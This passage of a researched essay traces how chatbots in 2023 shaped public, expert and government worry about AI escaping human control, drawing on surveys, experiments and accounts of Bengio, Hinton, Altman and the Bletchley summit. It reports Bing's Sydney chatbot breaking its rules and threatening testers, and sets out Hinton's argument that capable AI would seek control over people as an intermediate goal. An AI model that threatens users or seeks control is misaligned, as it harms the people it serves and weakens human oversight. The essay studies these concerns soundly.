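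Microsoft executives defended the decision to test in public. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), an NPR report, quotes another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, on "a handful of examples" among a million testers.

This is OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, and the episode partly supports it. Testers found the problem within about a week, before most people had access, and Microsoft could restrict the chatbot quickly. But Scott overstated the case. O'Brien got hostile replies after a handful of questions, so discovering them didn't require a two-hour session. Microsoft had also tested a prototype in India. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic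 output, and called it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those protections. He acknowledged that a company that tries to anticipate every conversation may lose to its competitors.

That week, OpenAI was also responding to users who had shared chatbot answers they considered politically biased or offensive. The company explained its training methods and published some of its instructions to human reviewers, according to *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023). So even at the height of the Bing story, some criticism of chatbots was unrelated to fears of machines escaping control.

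### A concrete example of a misbehaving AI

Until then, people who wanted to explain how an AI might turn against its users mostly had to rely on fiction or thought experiments. Now they could point to a named chatbot, released by one of the world's largest companies, that had broken its rules and threatened people who could be interviewed. The newsletter The Batch compared its style to "a classic Hollywood rogue AI" in *Bing Unbound*. Von Hagen told TIME that many people had blamed earlier warnings on reading too much science fiction, but that more of them were taking notice "now it's part of a consumer product".

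People who already worried about advanced AI saw the episode as an opportunity to draw attention to the risks. Connor Leahy, who had once planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 and now ran an AI safety company, called Sydney "a warning shot". The idea also appeared in publications with little interest in technology. The American Spectator's *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue* expressed hope that the episode would be a "Sputnik moment" that drew researchers and officials into AI safety.

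Roose's own concerns changed. He had rolled his eyes at Lemoine the year before, and until this conversation he had thought that factual errors were the main problem with chatbots. Afterwards he worried that AI would learn to persuade people to do harm, and might eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts itself, though he didn't think Sydney was sentient. The Bing story was easier to believe than Lemoine's because several testers had independently obtained similar results and posted them.

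Still, Sydney's behavior wasn't loss of control as safety researchers define it. The chatbot couldn't carry out the hacking it wrote about, and Microsoft restricted it within days. It was more worrying that the developers hadn't foreseen what their product would write and couldn't fully explain it afterwards.

All of these reactions come from journalists, testers and people with a professional interest in AI. They show that the story was available to general readers, but not how many of those readers became frightened.

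### The Dutch panel study

One might have expected the public to react with what sociologists call a *moral panic*. This is usually defined as a sudden reaction that combines growing concern, hostility towards the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat and exaggeration of its size. Researchers have described moral panics about earlier technologies, including the social network Myspace. They often blame the news media, but they have rarely compared news reports with what the audience came to believe.

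In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They expected that if a panic was beginning, coverage would grow and portray ChatGPT as increasingly powerful and harmful, and that the public's views would move the same way, especially among people who read the most alarming coverage.

Researchers questioned members of an online panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT in four waves during 2023. An initial wave had recorded how many days a week each person read each of eleven newspapers and news sites. The researchers also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that these outlets published from January to October. Software translated the sentences that mentioned ChatGPT into English and classified each as positive, neutral or negative. Its classifications agreed fairly well with a human reader's on a sample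 of 100. The researchers used a much cruder method to estimate how powerful the articles made ChatGPT seem, measuring how strongly positive or negative they were and counting strong and weak words.

They then combined the two datasets by multiplying the days each person spent reading each outlet by the number of articles it had published on ChatGPT in the four weeks before the survey, and adding the results. Suppose Anna reads newspaper A five days a week and website B two days a week. If A published 20 articles and B published 10, her exposure is 5 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 120. The researchers took the logarithm of this score so that the heaviest readers wouldn't dominate the results. They also weighted coverage by its tone in a similar way, to distinguish people who read mostly favourable articles from those who read mostly unfavourable ones.

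The survey results were as follows. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two questions.

| 2023 | Jan/Feb | Mar/Apr | Jul/Aug | Sep/Oct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 1,212 | 1,083 | 910 | 750 |
| Newly aware, among those previously unaware | 56% | 38% | 39% | 28% |
| Aware of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society, from 1 (none) to 7 (large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
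| Makes society worse (1) or better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

For the first wave, "previously unaware" includes all respondents because the researchers assumed that almost nobody had heard of ChatGPT before its launch. The third row is calculated from the second. In January and February, 44% of respondents hadn't heard of ChatGPT. By the next wave, 38% of that group had, which left 44% × 62%, or about 27% of all respondents. Of those still unaware, 61% remained so in the summer, and 72% of that remaining group did in the autumn. This left 17% of all respondents unaware in the summer and 12% in the autumn, so 88% had heard of ChatGPT by the end.

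Awareness clearly spread very fast, but this calculation assumes that people who left the panel learned about ChatGPT at the same rate as those who stayed, and more than a third of the respondents left. From the published numbers, roughly 138 of those who left hadn't heard of ChatGPT when last asked. If none of them ever heard of it, the final figure for the original 1,212 respondents would be about 81%, and if all did, about 92%. The survey may also have raised awareness, since anyone asked about ChatGPT in January had heard of it by March.

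Reading the news helped spread awareness of ChatGPT. Dubèl and colleagues' model predicts that, among people who hadn't yet heard of it, 54% of those with fairly high exposure to coverage would learn of it by the next wave, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. The model controls for age, education, social media use and enthusiasm for technology.

The other signs of a panic didn't appear. Coverage rose early in the year and then fell. Its overall tone didn't change, though negative sentences became less common and neutral ones more common. Dubèl and colleagues also report that people came to expect slightly less impact on society and became slightly more positive about it.

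The averages in the table for these last two trends change direction partway through. Between the first two waves, people came to expect a larger and worse impact, as the panic hypothesis predicts. The researchers' model compares each answer with the same person's previous answer, so its estimated trend starts only in March and April, when views were most negative. After that, the expected impact fell slightly and opinions of it recovered.

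Average opinion dipped in the spring, after the Bing conversations and around the time of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The drop was only a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, too small to link to those events with confidence. Some of it may also have come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT, who now counted towards the average and may have been more sceptical from the start. Whatever its cause, the drop had disappeared by the autumn. Average opinion stayed slightly negative throughout, which looks more like mild scepticism than panic.

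The tone of the coverage people were likely to have seen didn't predict their judgement of ChatGPT. The researchers could easily have missed a modest effect, because they knew which outlets people usually read but not which articles, and their measure left out what people heard on television or from friends. Still, the result counts against the idea that frightening news stories simply made readers afraid.

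### Posts on Twitter and Weibo

Social media posts cover the first weeks after the launch, which the Dutch survey missed. Miyazaki and colleagues analysed about 3 million English-language tweets that mentioned AI tools such as ChatGPT and image generators, from January 2019 to late March 2023. They used software to score the tone of each tweet and guessed users' occupations from their profiles. In most occupations, people wrote more positively about these tools than about other things. Illustrators were by far the most negative, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without permission.

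In a separate sample of tweets about AI in general, the number of people posting rose rapidly from December 2022. The tone became more positive in early 2023, but largely because people promoting cryptocurrencies had taken up a popular subject. Among 3,000 users, more posted about AI in the 60 days after they first mentioned one of the tools than in the 60 days before, but the average tone didn't change.

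In China, where people could use ChatGPT only through workarounds, the mood was less positive. For *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 145,219 posts about ChatGPT from the social network Weibo, dating from its launch to early May 2023. Before GPT-4 came out, 18.4% of the posts that mentioned AI were negative, 7.6% were positive, and the rest were neutral. The negative share of posts about exams and cheating fell from 41.9% before GPT-4 to 23.7% after it. In posts about education generally, the positive share rose from 2.3% to 4.4%.

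Tian and colleagues suggest that people warmed to ChatGPT as it improved and became more familiar. That's plausible, but schools were also responding to cheating at the time, and a comparison of two periods can't separate these causes. The researchers also searched for words such as "homework", "examination" and "cheating", so they were bound to find a lot of worry about schools.

Neither study shows what the general public thought. Twitter's users were younger than average, and people who post about a new technology are likely to be unusually interested in it. Software that scores tone can't distinguish fear of human extinction from irritation about copyright. The Twitter data also end just as the public debate about pausing AI development began. But both studies show that a great deal of discussion, even critical discussion, can take place without the tone getting steadily darker.

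### Did chatbots cause a panic?

Probably not, at least among the people these researchers studied. Attention grew extraordinarily fast, as the panic hypothesis predicts, but lasting alarm didn't follow.

Dubèl and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Moral panics often centre on children and other vulnerable groups, whereas people expected chatbots to affect highly skilled workers most. Journalists and governments may also have learned to respond to new technology more calmly. Finally, the panic may not have started yet, since children weren't using chatbots much in 2023. Their study ended in October 2023, so it can't rule out this last possibility.

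A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these studies asked people about AI escaping human control. The Dutch researchers asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and the social media studies measured the tone of posts about existing tools. A person can enjoy ChatGPT and still fear the systems that come after it. Roose said the same chatbot both fascinated and frightened him, and a survey that asked only whether he liked it would have missed his fear.

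## Scientists and executives issue warnings: March to November 2023

In the spring of 2023, well-known scientists and executives brought the question of whether AI could escape human control to a general audience by raising it repeatedly. Chatbots may have helped by showing experts what AI could already do, giving journalists readers who were curious about the subject, and letting politicians try the technology themselves. The evidence is strongest for the effect on experts.

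### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for much more than the non-profit's mild open letter of 2015. Dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would spend the time writing shared safety rules, and if the labs didn't quickly agree to pause, governments should impose a moratorium. People could have gone on using ChatGPT, since the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) excluded systems already on the market.

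The letter's four questions are whether to let machines flood us with propaganda, whether to automate all the jobs, whether to develop minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. Someone worried only about propaganda could have signed it sincerely, so the number of signatures doesn't measure fear of extinction. The letter cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the harms of language models by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru still objected to the letter because she thought it promoted a science-fiction scenario over problems that people already had.

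Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. So did Marcus, who had ridiculed Lemoine's claims the summer before, and Leahy, who had called Sydney a warning shot. The letter eventually received more than 31,000 signatures.

When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Altman later complained that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Yudkowsky thought the letter didn't go far enough and wanted an indefinite pause.

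No major developer paused, but the letter did attract publicity. In early May, the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic to discuss AI risks. It might well have done so without the letter, since ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 were all in the news.

### How ChatGPT changed Yoshua Bengio's mind

Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The award is often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and they won it for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

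Bengio already knew the argument that advanced AI might escape control. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the subject and understood the reasoning, but it hadn't changed how he felt about his work. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

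When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He hadn't expected a machine to master language so soon, and although ChatGPT made things up, most of its answers at least looked like reasoning. GPT-4 was visibly better at slow, deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He suspected that OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and training, without any new principle.

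Bengio had spent over two years working on a new method for closing the same gap. If scaling had already closed part of it and a new idea might close the rest, his old estimate of when human-level AI would arrive couldn't be right. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

This is fairly direct evidence that a chatbot changed an expert's mind. TIME describes his first reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He told WNYC Studios that the unexpected rise in the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had motivated the pause letter. The abilities persuaded him, and he discovered them in the same product everyone else was trying. GPT-4 clearly mattered too, so his change of mind was partly due to more capable models.

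Bengio's second reason for signing the letter was commercial competition. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he argued that ChatGPT had greatly increased it and given less cautious companies an advantage. He added that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier.

At that point Bengio was mainly worried that people would misuse AI, for example to manipulate voters, which he considered both likely and very dangerous. He thought it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 could become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he distanced himself from longtermism. ChatGPT had started his change of mind, but he came to worry about loss of control only after reading older work on AI safety by the small community that had worried about the risks for decades. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

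### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton, who was 75 and had worked at Google for a decade, had left the company. Hinton objected to the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. According to Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the company. He no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023).

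ChatGPT influenced Hinton's change of view less than one might assume. When Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked him what had changed, he named PaLM, a large language model at Google that could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding. He gave Kantrowitz (2026) the same reason three years later. In the passage quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he specified chatbots that Google had produced "before OpenAI".

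Hinton's other reason came from comparing computers with brains. He had spent most of his career building computer models of how the brain learns, and he had assumed that the brain was better. But a large language model has far fewer connections than a brain and, by his estimate, contains about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Digital systems can also be copied exactly, so thousands of copies can each learn from different data and pool what they have learned, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words.

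Bengio estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, transmitting a model made up of 100 billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 1,300 years. A computer can copy those 1.6 trillion bits in minutes. The comparison is a bit unfair to people, who don't need to transmit every connection in their brains to teach someone something, but it shows why Hinton thought the difference was fundamental.

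TIME (2023) dates Hinton's "slow eureka moment" to February 2023, when ChatGPT was widely popular and Google was hurrying to launch Bard. The University of Toronto, summarising a later talk, lists ChatGPT along with PaLM among the advances that alarmed him. Public chatbots may therefore have influenced when he became concerned. But in a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that things changed "for the general population when ChatGPT came out", and for him when he understood the advantages of digital intelligence. He could probably have reached the same view even if Google and OpenAI had never released a chatbot to the public.

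Hinton argued that AI might become dangerous without being hostile. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, speaking at a technology conference that May, expected developers to let AI systems set their own intermediate goals because this makes them more useful. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to seek it. Hinton gave Lazarus the example of a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control its mother, which will help it get whatever else it wants.

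Hinton saw no chance of a pause, because China wouldn't stop and companies had to compete. He praised Google for keeping its chatbots private while it was ahead, and thought the company had no choice but to release them once Microsoft had access to ChatGPT.

Hinton's departure from Google made headlines around the world. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023), published two days after the news, called sounding the alarm about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and mentioned Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former diplomat Henry Kissinger. ChatGPT probably made editors keener on such stories. Hinton's readers could open a chatbot and ask it to explain a joke, but readers had nothing like that to try when Hawking warned of the end of the human race in 2014. However, a famous scientist leaving Google to warn about his life's work is also a better story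 than one giving an opinion, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of chatbots.

### The scientific objection

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 prize and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, disagreed with the other two. He argued that language models know too little about the physical world and plan too poorly to become very intelligent, and that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. He expected engineers to build advanced AI gradually and design it to obey. An essay in Undark similarly argued that there is "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that forms hostile intentions.

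How soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control are separate questions. LeCun may have been closer to the others on timing than he sounded. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to the US Senate that July, lists all three prizewinners among the researchers who had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level. Capabilities have since grown quickly, and by June 2026 even Hinton was saying that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so arguments based on the weakness of language models are now much less convincing.

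The sceptics had a point about control in 2023. Hinton's argument about intermediate goals is plausible, but no system was capable enough to test it properly. His probability estimates are also rough. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he said that if you know very little about which of two things will happen, you should say 50%, which he called a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal. In 2025 he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, and called that a gut feeling.

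Bengio conceded that no experiment could settle the matter, because nobody has experience with machines more intelligent than people. He argued that scientists and decision-makers should treat uncertainty differently. He cited a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A 10% chance is too low for a scientist to announce a chain reaction, but a government would be reckless to ignore it.

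The scientific objection is therefore strong against people who claim to know that AI will cause a catastrophe, but fairly weak against those who say governments should prepare for one. To reject preparation, LeCun needed to be very confident that AI would be easy to control, and his argument for that was no better tested than Hinton's.

### Sam Altman asks for regulation

On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee with Marcus and an executive from IBM. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, spoken in a software clone of his voice. The evening before, Altman had talked about the technology to dozens of members of the House of Representatives over dinner.

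Altman told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. Blumenthal quoted an old blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term nightmare. Altman responded about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then spoke of causing "significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction.

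A senator who had tried the product and was worried enough to hold a hearing was mainly concerned about unemployment and faked voices. First-hand experience got politicians interested in AI but didn't necessarily make them fear losing control of it. The person at the hearing best placed to explain that fear made little attempt to do so.

Many people suspected Altman's motives. One suspicion was that talk of dangerous power works as advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it seem impressive. Another was that established companies want regulation that smaller competitors can't afford. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes that year's warnings as battles between factions, some of them motivated by business revenue.

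Some facts fit this argument. OpenAI could have met licensing requirements more easily than a start-up. A week after the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, though he soon took this back. Musk, who had signed the call for a pause, announced his own AI company in July. The essay in Undark also argues that warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less of a company than fixing the harms its products already cause. This fits the leading developers' behaviour quite well, since their chief executives later endorsed a statement about extinction but none of them agreed to a pause.

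But Altman published that blog post in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, so he didn't invent the fear to sell ChatGPT. He could also have been sincere in asking for regulation. Developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which any company that is careful alone risks falling behind, and a law that binds everyone is the obvious way out. Bengio suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for rules of this kind. But a chief executive who wanted to keep out competitors would ask for them too, so we can't judge Altman's sincerity from the request alone.

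The suspicion of a commercial motive also doesn't fit people who had little to sell, such as Bengio, a professor, and Hinton, who had just quit his job. Hinton spoke up for his former employer, but what he said about AI was hardly advertising.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The several hundred signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

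The new statement contained one worry and no demand, whereas the pause letter had combined several worries with a demand that companies disliked. People who disagreed about policy could therefore all sign the statement, including those who were building the systems. It was also harder to misread, because nobody could sign it out of concern about propaganda alone.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the week before the statement was published, and about a week after it he announced an international summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

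Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 US adults online about the statement on 2 and 3 June and adjusted the results to represent the population. It estimated that 59% agreed that the risk should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. But in their daily lives, 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all, almost the same as the 71% in April.

The poll also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people would have said zero. In April, the same organisation had offered a scale of verbal answers and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction "not at all likely". Public opinion can't have changed that much in two months, so many people presumably had no settled view and were responding to the kind of scale they were given.

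To find out why people disagreed with the statement, the organisation put it to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. The 342 who disagreed gave the following reasons, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Some gave more than one reason, and others gave none of these.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
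| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for instance because it isn't conscious | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those with other priorities objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, or brought up climate change. Younger people did this more often than older people (43% against 28%). Some of them might well support action on AI if they weren't asked to rank it with nuclear war. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample wasn't representative and the reasons people give for their opinions aren't always the real ones.

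The comments also show that using AI products can be reassuring. One person couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably and concluded that dangerous AI wasn't close. Another thought AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". A third argued that companies clearly control their systems because they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Bengio also looked first for ChatGPT's mistakes, but he was comparing it with what he had expected AI to do by then. People without such expectations may notice only the mistakes.

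*From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* argues that messages about extinction won't build the public movement that AI regulation needs. Polling after the statement is consistent with this, since agreement was high but worry hardly changed. But the statement may have been aimed more at governments than at voters, and it had some success with governments.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

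In June 2023, a few weeks after the statement, the leading scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial made the same objection that Gebru had made to the pause letter, that attention is limited and concern about extinction takes it away from biased algorithms and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also quotes a Washington Post article from a week later that dismissed extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk".

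Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

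The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening sentences, about AI as an existential risk. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, and the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

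These are the main effects of reading the extinction headlines:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
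| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass that test by chance if every effect were zero, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

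The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, though usually by too little to rule out chance. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed the threshold. It's the only result that looks like distraction, and Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Based on the published figures, the true change in Study 3 was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, which is consistent with a small amount of distraction but not with a fall as large as the one in Study 2.

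Regardless of what they had read, people in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened.

The experiments randomly assigned what participants read, so they are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds. But a real campaign lasts for months and has messengers such as Hinton, whom people may trust more than a headline. By February 2024, the participants, including the control group, had also lived through a year of such warnings. If the 2023 campaign had already distracted people from present harms, all four groups would have started out distracted, and the experiments couldn't have detected it.

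Participants could also give the top score to every danger on the list, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* accepts that the results weigh against a simple distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

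There is less evidence on institutions, but it doesn't support the critics either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* finds little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate problems, since attention to those problems has held steady, and in some cases grown, alongside it. This doesn't disprove the argument, because attention to immediate problems might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. But ChatGPT had increased attention to AI as a whole, so extinction could get more attention without immediate problems getting less.

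### The summit at Bletchley Park

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it began, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. At least in Washington, the present harms that were said to be neglected were also getting plenty of attention. The order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that present harms could be existential too, for instance to an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

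At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The declaration mentions problems of control but not extinction. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The countries also asked Bengio to lead a scientific report on the risks, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Sunak had already put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, in charge of the British task force that turned into the safety institute.

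Expert warnings seem to have prompted these events more directly than ChatGPT did. Sunak announced the summit just after the statement and his meeting with the companies' leaders, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Hawking, Musk and the Future of Life Institute had been warning governments since 2014, but no prime minister had organised a summit in response. By 2023 the scientists giving warnings were more eminent and more alarmed, the models were much better, and officials had seen a chatbot work. ChatGPT contributed to each of these changes, though it isn't possible to say how much, and it doesn't account for most of Hinton's change of mind.

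None of the governments at Bletchley proposed a pause. The six-month pause that the signatories had requested in March would have ended in September, and the companies trained new models during those months.

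## What AI researchers and officials believed before and after

Bengio and Hinton publicly changed their minds, but two famous scientists may not be typical of their field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and asked a larger group nearly the same questions in October 2023. Another team surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023. The researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner but didn't become more worried about it, while the officials became more pessimistic and much more supportive of regulation.

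### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at those conferences or four other venues, offering $50 for taking part, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

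Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when it would be feasible for "unaided machines" to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. They then asked everyone to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A 2016 survey had used almost the same questions.

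| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | | 48% | 38% |
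| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years over the next 14 months. The 48-year change for occupations is partly due to an unusually late date in 2022, when only 202 people answered that question. The 2023 date for occupations is 22 years earlier than the 2016 date.

ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, but so did GPT-4 and several competing chatbots, and nobody asked the respondents why they expected AI sooner. Many of them could have used GPT-3 before 2022, so they should have learned less from public access than everyone else did. But ChatGPT surprised at least one expert, Bengio.

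Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than forecasts of AI's overall pace. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Researchers expected 21 of them sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved by only one year.

The last row of the table shows that support for giving safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, but by only two points between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's launch. This also makes it harder to credit ChatGPT with making researchers take safety seriously.

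### Why the dates moved and the median risk did not

People answer the question about outcomes on the assumption that the machines will exist, so their answers don't reflect when they expect the machines to arrive. Suppose a researcher thinks such machines would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. In 2022 she sees a 50% chance that they will exist by 2060, and a year later she raises that to 70%. By her estimates, the chance that they exist by then and lead to catastrophe has risen from 2.5% to 3.5%. She now has more reason to worry about the next few decades, but her answer to the question about outcomes is still 5%.

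A question with a time limit might have detected this change. Grace and colleagues began asking about the chance of human extinction or something similar within 100 years only in 2023, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

The 5% itself didn't rise, even though earlier dates leave safety researchers less time, as Alexander had worried. Perhaps the respondents didn't think time was the main problem, or thought that new attention from governments made up for the lost time. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers' expectations about what would happen after machines reached this level also stayed much the same. In both years the median respondent gave about an even chance that AI doing its own research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

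The median can also miss changes in the answers, because many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. It stayed at 5% after ChatGPT's release, even though the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38%. If the 2022 share had been just over half, which is well within the sampling error, the median that year would have been 10%, and it would have halved after ChatGPT.

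### Median and mean

In 2023 each respondent also answered one of three questions that asked more directly about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Here are the results, along with those for the general question:

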